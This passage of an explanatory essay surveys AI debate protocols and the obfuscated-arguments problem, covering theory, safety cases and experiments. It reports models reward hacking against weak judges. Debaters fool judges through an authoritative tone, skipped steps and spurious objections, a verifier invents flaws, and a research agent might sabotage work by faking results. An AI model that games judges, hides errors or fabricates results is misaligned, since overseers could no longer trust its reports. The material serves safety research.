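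Depth has a similar effect. With two-thirds majorities throughout, reaching a 95% chance takes 44 debates at two levels, 2,641 at five, about 2.3 million at ten and about 1.8 trillion at twenty. In the original recursive debate, twenty levels needed only twenty rounds, because Bob always knew which way to go.

Making the argument wider adds very little to the judge's work. If Alice cites 999 papers at each split and says that 666 support the claim, ρ rises only from 3.88 to 3.99. The tree has about 100,000 times as many leaves, but ρ⁵ grows only from 882 to about 1,010. Most of the extra work falls on Alice, who has to answer ten times as many subclaims. The protocol therefore favours wide, shallow arguments that rest on a lot of evidence at once.

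A deep argument can still be practical if ρ stays close to 1. For twenty levels to take no more work than five levels of two-thirds majorities, ρ must be at most about 1.4. With a majority vote among 99 subclaims, ρ never gets that low, even when all 99 are true. It would if the rule needed only 29 of the 99 to be true, but few claims have that much spare support at every step.

### The lower bound

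Bob picks at random and has no view about where the flaw is, but Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on a given tree if its only access to human judgement is through questions to the oracle.

In the proof, the judge gets as much help as possible. Bob is honest and works with the judge, so the two count as one checker. The checker sees the entire argument tree from the start and may discuss it with Alice for as long as it likes. It may choose each question to the oracle after seeing the previous answers. Its only restriction is that it may ask at most m questions.

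The theorem concerns a tree in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ when all the answers are correct. For any such checker, someone could change the human answers at some of the leaves so that the conclusion is reversed, yet the checker's probability of accepting the claim changes by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both situations therefore needs

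m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For the tree of two-thirds majorities with five levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 794 questions. FBS debate uses 2,641 at this level of confidence, about 3.3 times the minimum.

The same tree shows how the proof works. Suppose the top claim is true, supported by 66 true subclaims out of 99, each of which has 66 true subclaims of its own, and so on. At the bottom, 66⁵ leaves, about 1.25 billion, support it. The conclusion reverses if 17 of the 66 true subclaims at the top become false, which happens if 17 of the 66 below each of those become false, and so on down to the leaves. This changes 17⁵ human answers, about 1.4 million.

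Those 1.4 million leaves can be chosen in many ways, and whatever pattern the checker follows in its questions, at least one choice gives it a chance of at most m in 882 of hitting a changed answer. Until it hits one, everything it sees, including what Alice says, is the same in both situations, so it has no reason to change its verdict even though the correct verdict has changed.

Alice's weights from the linear program guarantee that such a choice exists, for the same reason that Bob could not beat 1/ρ in the hide-and-seek game. The rest of the proof shows that sensitivity multiplies from level to level, so the whole tree has sensitivity at least ρᵈ. Li and colleagues note that earlier work by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan on combining Boolean functions leads to the same scale.

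They call their protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to every tree with a given sensitivity, not only to specially chosen bad cases. They submitted the paper as a preprint on 1 October 2026, and it contains proofs but no experiments. The error in the first prover-estimator theorem shows that a mistake in this kind of work can go unnoticed for a while, but these proofs are much shorter and easier to check.

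### What the bound does not rule out

The bound applies to a fixed tree, so Alice may avoid a high penalty by finding a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion. It also assumes that every leaf is a different question. If all 99 leaves of a conjunction were the same question, a single answer would settle the claim.

The number m includes Bob's questions to the oracle as well as the judge's, but Bob can predict the answers to his own without using human time. He could play the 2,641 debates against copies of Alice, predict the judge's answer at each leaf, and call on a person only where he expects Alice to be wrong. If his predictions were good, the human work would fall to about one answer for each disputed claim, but the computation would stay the same.

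Li and colleagues mention the extreme version of this, doubly-efficient debate over the full tree. It needs only one human answer, but the debaters have to work through all the leaves, which is usually infeasible.

Li and colleagues leave open two ways past the bound. One is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which he doesn't need in FBS debate. The lower bound allows Alice any strategy, however much computation it takes, but a real Alice has limited computation, and a better protocol might let Bob exploit that. The proposal to test her on planted problems attempted this.

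Bob may also have learned something in training about where mistakes tend to be, and even partial knowledge greatly improves his odds. The bound doesn't account for this knowledge, because it treats every human answer as unknown until someone asks for it.

The other way is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. Some of the most powerful results on interactive proofs, including the theorem that a single prover can convince a checker of anything in PSPACE, use the internal structure of the computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods will carry over to people, because a protocol would have to "read the code" of human judgement. Some other assumption about the oracle might still be enough. Chen and colleagues, for example, assumed that the oracle had low degree, and that was enough for their protocol.

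## Do the questions that matter have error-tolerant arguments?

Prover-estimator debate and FBS debate both reject an honest answer if every argument for it is fragile. How much they add to the earlier protocols therefore depends on how many important questions have an argument that survives a few mistakes. Nobody has measured this, but Barnes, Pfau and Irving discussed it in June 2025 in the comments under the post that announced prover-estimator debate.

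### The exchange between Barnes, Pfau and Irving

Barnes was impressed by the technical work and called it a big accomplishment to state the problem in a form that allows proofs. But she did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She found the paper's title, with its claim to avoid obfuscation, "a bit misleading".

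Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may rarely come up in practice, because debaters may not be able to build one for every claim they choose. She thought her own method for building them might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised. Second, debaters may usually be able to defend what they know with a compact, stable argument.

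Barnes thought counterexamples to the second possibility were easy to find. She mentioned one from Christiano, a model that learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated texts. Such a model may know what a word means only from faint patterns across a huge amount of text, which no short argument can convey. She allowed that such cases might be rare. The honest debaters in her 2019 experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

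Her other hope was for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA example, mathematical concepts let a debater quickly check any lemma in the proof that the primality test works, but nothing helps a debater find the range that contains the factor. A protocol that distinguished these cases could accept long, fragile arguments whenever the debaters would be able to find any flaw in them. It would still miss anything a model has learned but cannot justify in terms people understand.

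Prover-estimator debate does not try to recognise this difference. Barnes said that it does not solve the examples in the 2020 post.

Pfau asked Barnes to explain. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments need only threaten completeness, but that most people familiar with the problem had not. He thought the result should change their minds considerably. Barnes replied that she had always thought of it this way, and that the 2020 post was about how to tell some honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

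They therefore disagreed about how much it matters to lose correct answers. Barnes cared about how many more honest arguments the judge can accept. Her standard is more demanding, and it is the right one for deciding whether the problem is solved, because a judge can be safe just by rejecting every argument. But Pfau was also right that a training method that stops rewarding obfuscation is an improvement even if it covers few questions.

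Pfau agreed that researchers should find out how often stable arguments exist. He already expected language models to apply what they learn on checkable questions to ones that are harder to check, and to do so well enough to be usable. In his view, the practical value of debate depends on how much effort it takes to make that generalization more reliable.

### Making an argument stable by voting

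Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn independent evidence into a stable argument using a method that goes back to John von Neumann, who showed in the 1950s how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. They replace each question to a person with several questions that bear on the same point and take the majority answer.

The earlier claim needed all nine of its subclaims, so Bob's estimates of 90% for each left it with only a 39% chance of being true. Suppose instead that Alice supports each subclaim with nine pieces of evidence, and Bob gives each piece a 90% chance of holding up, regardless of what he has already drawn. The majority for any one subclaim then fails only 0.09% of the time, and all nine majorities hold 99.2% of the time. These errors of ten percentage points in the evidence lower the conclusion's probability by less than one point.

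The theorem requires s pieces of evidence for every human judgement. Each piece must lead a person to the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), given the answers on the other pieces, where n is the length of the question. For ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this allows one error in 40,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that pieces with only a two-thirds chance of being right would also be enough if Alice supplies more of them. The number of pieces grows roughly as cᵈ, where d is the depth of the tree and c measures the length of the full argument, as before. For c = 4 and d = 2, it is 16 times a constant.

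The condition about the other pieces makes the evidence independent. Nine studies that all use one faulty dataset do not meet it, because if one is wrong, the others probably are too. The protocol cannot detect this, since according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, no series of questions to the human-judgement oracle can verify the condition. Someone must therefore know where the evidence came from and whether people's doubts about different pieces are linked.

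Voting also turns a question of usefulness into one of safety. The debate then decides whether most of the evidence supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. These two questions almost always have the same answer if the evidence is independent. Otherwise, Alice can answer every subclaim honestly, present a stable argument and still win with a false conclusion.

FBS debate gains nothing from this construction. If Alice lies about one of the nine subclaims, Bob picks it with probability 1/9. If each subclaim rests on nine pieces of evidence, she has to lie about five of the 81 pieces, and his chance of picking a lie falls to 5/81, or about 1 in 16. Voting also does not protect against errors that occur together, which the sensitivity measure used by Li and colleagues allows for.

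### When pieces of evidence share a flaw

A forum post from August 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, analyzes what happens to the vote when independence fails. Its author says that nobody who works on debate has reviewed it, and presents it as a formal treatment of a problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already raised. The main result is correct, but one of the post's claims is wrong.

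The post describes a case where all the evidence for a subclaim shares a blind spot, such as a common source. The source is wrong with probability p, and then every piece of evidence is wrong. Otherwise every piece is right. A judge who checks pieces one at a time sees an error rate of p, as with independent evidence. But the majority is also wrong with probability p, however many pieces Alice adds.

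The post calls this blind spot the worst case for any given amount of correlation. It isn't, because a majority fails as soon as just over half of the pieces are wrong, so a flaw that spoils all of them does more damage than it needs to. For nine pieces that are each wrong 10% of the time, the results are:

| How the nine pieces fail | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.09% |
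| All nine together | 10% |
| Five at a time, chosen at random | 18% |

The post also gives a ceiling on the failure rate. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two pieces, and there are very many pieces, the ceiling is

r × p(1 − p) / (r × p(1 − p) + (½ − p)²).

This is a valid upper limit but too high when the correlation is strong. For p = 10% and r = 1, it gives 36%, although the shared blind spot causes failure only 10% of the time. No pattern of errors could push the failure rate above 20%, because if at least half the evidence were wrong at once more than 20% of the time, the average error rate would be above 10%.

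According to the post, with a correlation of 0.01, any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent votes. This is correct for how much the vote share varies, but it makes the evidence look safer than it is. With a 10% error rate, a majority of 100 independent votes would be wrong less than once in 10²⁰ cases, while a majority of votes with a correlation of 0.01 could be wrong in up to about 0.56% of cases, or 1 in 180.

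The harm from a blind spot also depends on the error rate and the number of judgements. At the theorem's rate of one error in 40,000, a blind spot under one judgement hardly matters. An argument that needs a million judgements, each with its own blind spot, would contain about 25 wrong judgements. With three independent pieces of evidence for each judgement, the chance that the majority is wrong on even one judgement would be about 0.2%.

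The post suggests a partial defence, in which judges estimate the correlation from past debates and refuse to rely on a vote when the ceiling is too high. But it notes that a patient dishonest prover could first build up a clean record. Small correlations are also hard to detect. With a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.01, two pieces of evidence for the same subclaim are both wrong 1.09% of the time instead of 1%. A judge who compared one pair per subclaim would need nearly 100,000 subclaims with known answers to detect the difference reliably.

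Little is known about how strong such correlations are in practice. The Towers of Hanoi experiment measured some correlation between the errors of copies of one model, but only on a very simple task.

### Which kinds of argument tolerate errors

The table sorts some common kinds of argument from most to least error-tolerant. The order comes from reasoning about the structure of each kind, and the figures in the examples below the table are illustrative. No study has counted how many real arguments fall into each group.

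| Kind of argument | Example | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Most trials find that a drug works | Errors in many studies, or one flaw that many of them share |
| Forecast from several indicators | Sales will fall, according to most of 20 separate indicators | Errors in many indicators, or a common cause behind them |
| Forecast from a chain of events | A bridge will open on time if six approvals arrive | One failed step |
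| Mathematical proof | A theorem follows from 200 lemmas | One false lemma |
| Security claim about code | A program has no exploitable bug | One bug anywhere |

Literature reviews are the best case for the newer protocols, but leaving out one study at a time does not reveal a flaw that many studies share. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and 40 of the 66 use the same faulty dataset. If we leave out one of those 40, 65 of the remaining 98 papers still support the claim, but if we leave out all 40, only 26 of the remaining 59 do.

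Even a review has points where one mistake can ruin the whole result. UK AISI expects most computations in practice to have such points, and gives the example of spelling out a question before collecting evidence on it. If a review of caffeine and learning measures the wrong kind of learning, adding more good studies will not correct the mistake. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone, including Bob, knows where these points are, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. UK AISI suspects that accidental mistakes at these points do less harm than deliberate ones, so a weaker form of stability might be enough, but nobody has yet made this precise.

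A forecast can belong in either half of the table. If a bridge needs six approvals and each has an independent 95% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all six arrive on time is 74%. If the true chance for each is 85%, the combined chance is only 38%, so a ten-point error in each step produces a 36-point error in the forecast.

Forecasts about extremes can be just as fragile without any chain of events. A comment under the 2025 announcement gives the example of whether the largest human is male, which depends on how likely a random man is to be larger than a random woman. Suppose sizes follow bell curves of equal width, with four billion people of each sex. If the random man is larger 50% of the time, the largest person is equally likely to be either sex. At 55%, the largest person is a man about three times out of four.

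Mathematical proofs tolerate no errors, but debaters may be good at finding their flaws. The newer protocols would give an honest Alice almost nothing for a proof with 200 true lemmas, even if both debaters could check every lemma in seconds. Ordinary recursive debate would handle such a proof well, because an honest Bob would go straight to any false lemma. Barnes's second hope would fill this gap. Proofs written in a formal language don't need a debate, because a program can check every step.

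Security claims are harder still, because tests can show only that code usually works. If a program passes 1,000 random tests, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs. But an attacker will not choose inputs at random and needs only one failure to break the program's security.

Some questions do not fit in the table. Pfau suggested testing debate on the question of whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like here. He chose the problem as a stand-in for research advice in general, which developers may also want to use debate for.

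### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

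Their case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. This share stays small during use, because training continues.
4. That many errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. To support it, Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation called M, which expands every argument and counterargument in the tree and queries a simulated human judge about every leaf. Running M is infeasible, so developers run debates instead. The second claim then depends on two further claims.

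One claim is that debate gives the same answers as M, apart from small errors. The claim is false if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, because M would reach the faulty leaf and a debate would probably miss it. Buhl and colleagues say that a complete safety case should include a proof of this claim for whichever protocol developers use.

The other is that for most tasks M's answers are true and stay true despite small errors. This requires stability, accurate judges, and questions that this kind of argument can settle. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to show stability, so they left the space for evidence blank. They also list as open questions whether stability is a real problem and whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted.

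They say that if stability fails for a question, prover-estimator debate returns no answer, so the protocol stays safe but becomes less useful. This is somewhat optimistic, because the guarantee covers only Alice's average payoff, and developers cannot tell from a low average which answers to discard.

The company would also still have to make research decisions. If it used answers that no debate had tested, it would be relying on Pfau's expectation that models apply what they have learned to looser questions, without the guarantee that debate was supposed to add.

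Buhl and colleagues suggest replacing an unstable M with a stable version. The safety case would then also need to claim that both versions give nearly the same answers. If developers create the stable version by voting, this claim depends on the independence that the protocol cannot check.

One of the sketch's safeguards seems to have this problem. Before anyone uses the agent's paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. A paper with 200 claims passes only if all 200 are true, so an honest agent has to defend every one. The question could instead be whether the main conclusion holds, which may be more stable, but this would let individual false claims through. Independent evidence for each claim could help with prover-estimator debate, but would take much more work.

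UK AISI makes a similar bet in its research agenda. If researchers solve the obfuscated arguments problem, it expects theory to guarantee that a system succeeds in all but a small fraction ε of cases. It also says that the worst case for safety is a capable model that can choose which cases it fails.

### How to find out

Irving told Barnes that he wanted more debates with human participants and more datasets for detecting obfuscated arguments. He thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. UK AISI has since listed a dataset on obfuscated arguments among the projects it wants researchers to take up.

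Barnes recommended well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high standard of success, such as reaching the correct answer very reliably. If researchers only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, they need many debates, which pushes them towards cheap, shallow ones.

An experiment on how common stable arguments are could go as follows:

1. Researchers draw questions at random from the work a debate-trained system would do, such as the research decisions in the safety case. They choose questions whose answers they can later confirm.
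2. A team that knows the correct answer writes the least sensitive argument for it that it can find, and calculates the sensitivity at each level.
3. Another team does the same for a wrong answer.
4. Experts check several pieces of evidence for each of a sample of subclaims, and record how often the pieces are wrong together.

A hundred questions would be enough to estimate what share of questions have a suitable honest argument, to within about ten percentage points. The estimate would be a lower bound, because a team can overlook a stable argument, as Barnes suspected her own debaters had. Step 3 would show how often a wrong answer can look equally well supported, and step 4 would give the first direct estimate of the correlation that voting depends on.

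If most questions had an error-tolerant argument for the right answer and few had one for a wrong answer, the protocols that require error tolerance would cover most of what the safety case needs. If few questions had such an argument for the right answer, developers would need the other kind of protocol Barnes described, which uses the debaters' knowledge of where a flaw would be.

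## Can models build, find and recognise hidden flaws?

Obfuscated arguments can exist, but it is unclear how often they would trouble real debaters. The clearest examples come from cryptography and formal logic, and the others come from a few people who struggled with physics problems. If language models can rarely build such arguments, or if their opponents can usually find the flaw, ordinary recursive debate may be good enough for most questions.

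In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes suggested that a debater can spread an error over many leaves only in special circumstances, and that researchers might learn to identify these circumstances. She proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether there is a reason it is difficult.

Barnes was less sure about knowledge that a model has learned from many examples, and she thought arguments would often rest on such knowledge. Even then, a debater might soon find it hard to keep a lie consistent. With the model that learns to translate without seeing translated texts, for example, a debater who gives a word a false meaning has to make that meaning fit every other sentence containing the word.

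The reply to Barnes was that Bob can usually beat weak obfuscation by working longer, but that this does not work for factoring. A computer that tried a thousand trillion candidate factors of RSA-2048 every second for a century would cover less than 1 in 10²⁸⁰ of the range, so doubling Bob's computing power would not help him.

### Early experiments with language models

Most early experiments tested a different problem, where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and often hid the passage from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, reviews some of this work and lists obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were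 copies of GPT-4.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two earlier studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models could beat consultancy, but the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage being debated. Kenton and others (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where debate's advantage was smaller.

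*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first clear gains from training the debaters, again on QuALITY.

An honest debater in these experiments could usually refute a false claim about a passage by quoting the passage. None of the studies singled out cases in which a debater knew an argument was wrong but could not find the flaw, so they give no evidence either way on hidden flaws.

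### Training against a weaker judge

By 2026, researchers were training much more capable models through debate. Such training often leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rises while its answers get worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent reduces reward hacking.

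Alice, a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, Alice's model also played Bob, who wrote a critique of her solution before the judge ruled. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest.

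Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as she learned to fool the judge. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level through many more training steps. When Alice was trained on the correct answers, it reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This is good evidence that an opponent can make a weak judge harder to exploit, at least in mathematics.

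Bob also learned to exploit the judge. When he could write as much as he liked, he won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Like the character limits in the 2019 human debates, these limits leave him little room to explain a subtle error.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy rose there too, but Bob increasingly won with spurious objections. This is the reverse of an obfuscated argument, because Bob claims a flaw that does not exist.

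In both experiments, Bob read Alice's whole solution, and the judge ruled on her final answer. Bob could therefore show that she was wrong by solving the problem himself, without finding her mistake. Neither experiment tested what happens when he can't find the mistake and has no other way to win.

One of Kenton and colleagues' additional tests came closer. Trained on a fixed set of Alice's solutions using the correct answers, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. In some of these cases, Bob may have known that a solution was wrong without being able to say why, but Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback too noisy. Bob's reward alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it is low both when he misses the wrong step and when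 he names it but fails to persuade the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also found that, without an opponent, Alice fooled the judge by using an authoritative tone, skipping steps and declaring some problems flawed. They do not report that she spread small errors over a long argument. Training puts little pressure on a model to learn subtle ways of hiding errors while crude ones work, so obfuscated arguments may appear in training only when judges become harder to fool.

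### A first attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. They describe their experiment as the first of its kind.

The prover and the estimator began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They debated answers to QuALITY questions, and a larger model judged the claims at the leaves. In each round of training, the estimator learned to match the larger model's verdicts on the subclaims. The prover's strategy changed every fifth round.

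Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

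Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the small scale was not the only cause. Their results are too limited to show this, because the largest model trained for only 120 rounds and the judge's verdicts were noisy. Still, the experiment supports Pfau's earlier concern that a good strategy for Bob may exist in theory but be hard to find through training.

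Guan and Hou's work does not show how the protocol performs on obfuscated arguments. The trees were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws. They also trained the estimator on verdicts about individual subclaims. Developers would not have those verdicts for a real obfuscated argument, because nobody would know which subclaim was false.

### When a critic helps

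Elasky and colleagues studied debate without training. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy said whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

The table compares debate with consultancy. The gain is in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

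| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
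| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The two programming pairs that gained little or nothing had about as large a difference in solving ability as the pair that gained 14 points. The gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since there were only five pairs.

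The critic may need to know more than the judge about whether a solution is wrong, but this knowledge might not help against an obfuscated argument, where the critic cannot back it up. The experiment can't settle this, because its tasks have short refutations. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input for which it produces the wrong output, without finding the faulty line. Elasky and colleagues also scored critics on whether they correctly agreed or disagreed, so the score does not distinguish a critic with a specific objection from one with only a correct suspicion.

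*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates training by generating several responses and keeping the one that does best with the judge. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Choosing the best of ten responses raised accuracy by 20 to 40%. This selection sometimes led to judge hacking, which extra rounds of debate reduced. Selecting the critic's responses as well as the proposer's made no clear difference.

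Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a critic who did not train alongside Alice gave no benefit. The results may differ because selection can only choose among responses a model already gives, while training can teach Alice new tricks that an unchanging Bob has never seen. Obfuscation might be one of those tricks, but a program could check every answer in these tasks, and the study included no arguments whose flaws the critic could not find.

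### How far people and models can be trusted as judges

Every protocol that ends at a leaf relies on the judge to judge the leaf correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

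Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. The accuracy of weighted group votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The honest debater in these debates could cite facts and did not have to search a long argument for a mistake, so this experiment does not test hidden flaws either. It does show that real judges are much less reliable than the oracle in the theorems. A leaf should be easier to judge than a dispute about an unfamiliar technology, but if judges were only 57.6% accurate on leaves, Bob would often lose even if he went straight to the flaw.

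### Knowing that a proof is wrong and finding the wrong step

Tests of proof checking come closer to the problem, because some measure both whether a model can detect that a proof is wrong and whether it can find the mistake. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses two scores. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that a system correctly labels valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires the system to identify the first wrong step in each invalid proof.

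Suppose a system rejects 90 out of 100 flawed proofs but names the right step in only 60. In the other 30, it seems to be in the same position as a debater facing an obfuscated argument. But in some of those, the system will have rejected the proof because of a mistake it imagined. To count the cases that do match the debater's position, researchers would need to know how sure the system was and whether it had good reasons for rejecting the proof.

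In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), most models struggled to find the first wrong step in students' solutions, even when they could see a correct solution to the same problem. A corrected version of the student's own solution usually helped more. Bob is in a similar position when he has a good argument of his own that is organised differently from Alice's, as Barnes and Christiano feared.

Models also miss errors in steps that they could judge correctly in isolation. In that study, Qwen2.5-72B-Math often repeated a student's mistake when rewriting the solution, although it could solve the same step on its own. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on formal proofs that a program can check. Models often wrote proofs containing errors that they rejected when they saw the same inference alone.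 This is encouraging for debate, which isolates one step for the judge, but Bob still has to choose that step or test all of them.

Bob may also dispute the step where an error shows instead of the step where it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this risk for systems that check reasoning step by step. Suppose step 3 of Alice's argument is wrong and leads to an absurd result at step 40. If Bob disputes step 40, the judge may find that it follows from step 39, and Bob then loses even though he was right about the conclusion.

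### Length and other reasons for missing an error

Errors can be harder to find in long texts, even when no single step is difficult. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), GPT-4o generally found fewer errors as responses grew longer, and it missed more in the middle than near the beginning or end. A smaller model, trained to score responses, was less affected by length but did best on errors near the end. Newer models may handle long texts better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

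Splitting a text into short pieces should reduce this kind of mistake. It does not help with the RSA argument, where every claim is already short and Bob still cannot tell which one is false. A fall in accuracy as length increases is therefore not enough to show that an argument is obfuscated.

Whether models find a flaw also depends on the kind of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning about images and asked models to find them. In a repeat test with five attempts per chain, every attempt found the contradictions, but for 58% of the chains with an omission, all five attempts missed it. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, fifty attempts would find more than 99% of the omissions. But if the models consistently miss certain omissions, more attempts will not help. Omission is also a natural way for a dishonest debater to hide a flaw,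 because the text contains no false statement for Bob to quote.

Natural errors in research mathematics can be sparse. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test from AI-written proofs for research-level problems, which two or three mathematicians had refereed. Of the 16 proofs, 13 are flawed, and they contain 24 known errors, fewer than two per flawed proof on average. The test leaves out a fourth AI system whose proofs each contained many errors. If a proof had 200 steps and two were wrong, checking 20 steps at random would find an error only 19% of the time.

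Some errors in a proof do not overturn its conclusion. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) separates fatal errors from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix without changing the proof's strategy. In a debate that ends at a single leaf, an honest Alice could lose over a recoverable error. Such labels could help researchers estimate how many flawed proofs contain only recoverable errors.

These collections can only include natural errors that somebody found. A proof with a flaw that no referee could find counts as correct. The tests can therefore show that models are worse than experts at finding mistakes, but not how often both would miss one. Researchers need to plant errors, or use problems with hidden solutions, to measure that.

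There is less evidence on long programs. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier work found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in model-written code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist. Larger models also wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise. It is not clear which effect is stronger when two copies of a strong model debate a program too large for either to read closely.

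### Training a model to find flaws

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. This verifier lists the problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on how closely its score matched an expert's. They noticed that a verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score while making up the problems it listed.

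They therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems on the list were real and justified the score. With this addition, the quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. So finding real flaws was partly a separate skill from recognising bad proofs, and training could improve it. Li and colleagues call this method debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

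Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. An earlier version had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. On the hardest problems, the new model revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts confirmed that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For problems it did not fully solve, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

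This is the best evidence so far that models can learn to find real flaws in difficult arguments. But the proofs are short enough for a model to read in full, and repeated checks help only if each has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. A set of 64 independent checks will miss a flaw about 4% of the time if each check has a 5% chance of finding it, but about 94% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. Shao and colleagues wanted a model that writes correct proofs, so they had no reason to train one to hide its mistakes.

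### An experiment with flaws in known places

Testing the problem directly requires arguments for which Bob knows that the conclusion is false and only the researchers know, or can later find out, where the flaw is. The researchers should also be able to make the flaw easier or harder to find. Several kinds of question would work:

| Question | How Bob knows that Alice is wrong | How researchers know where the flaw is | How to make it harder to find |
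|---|---|---|---|
| Does a number have a smaller prime factor? | He runs a primality test | They chose the factors | Use larger factors |
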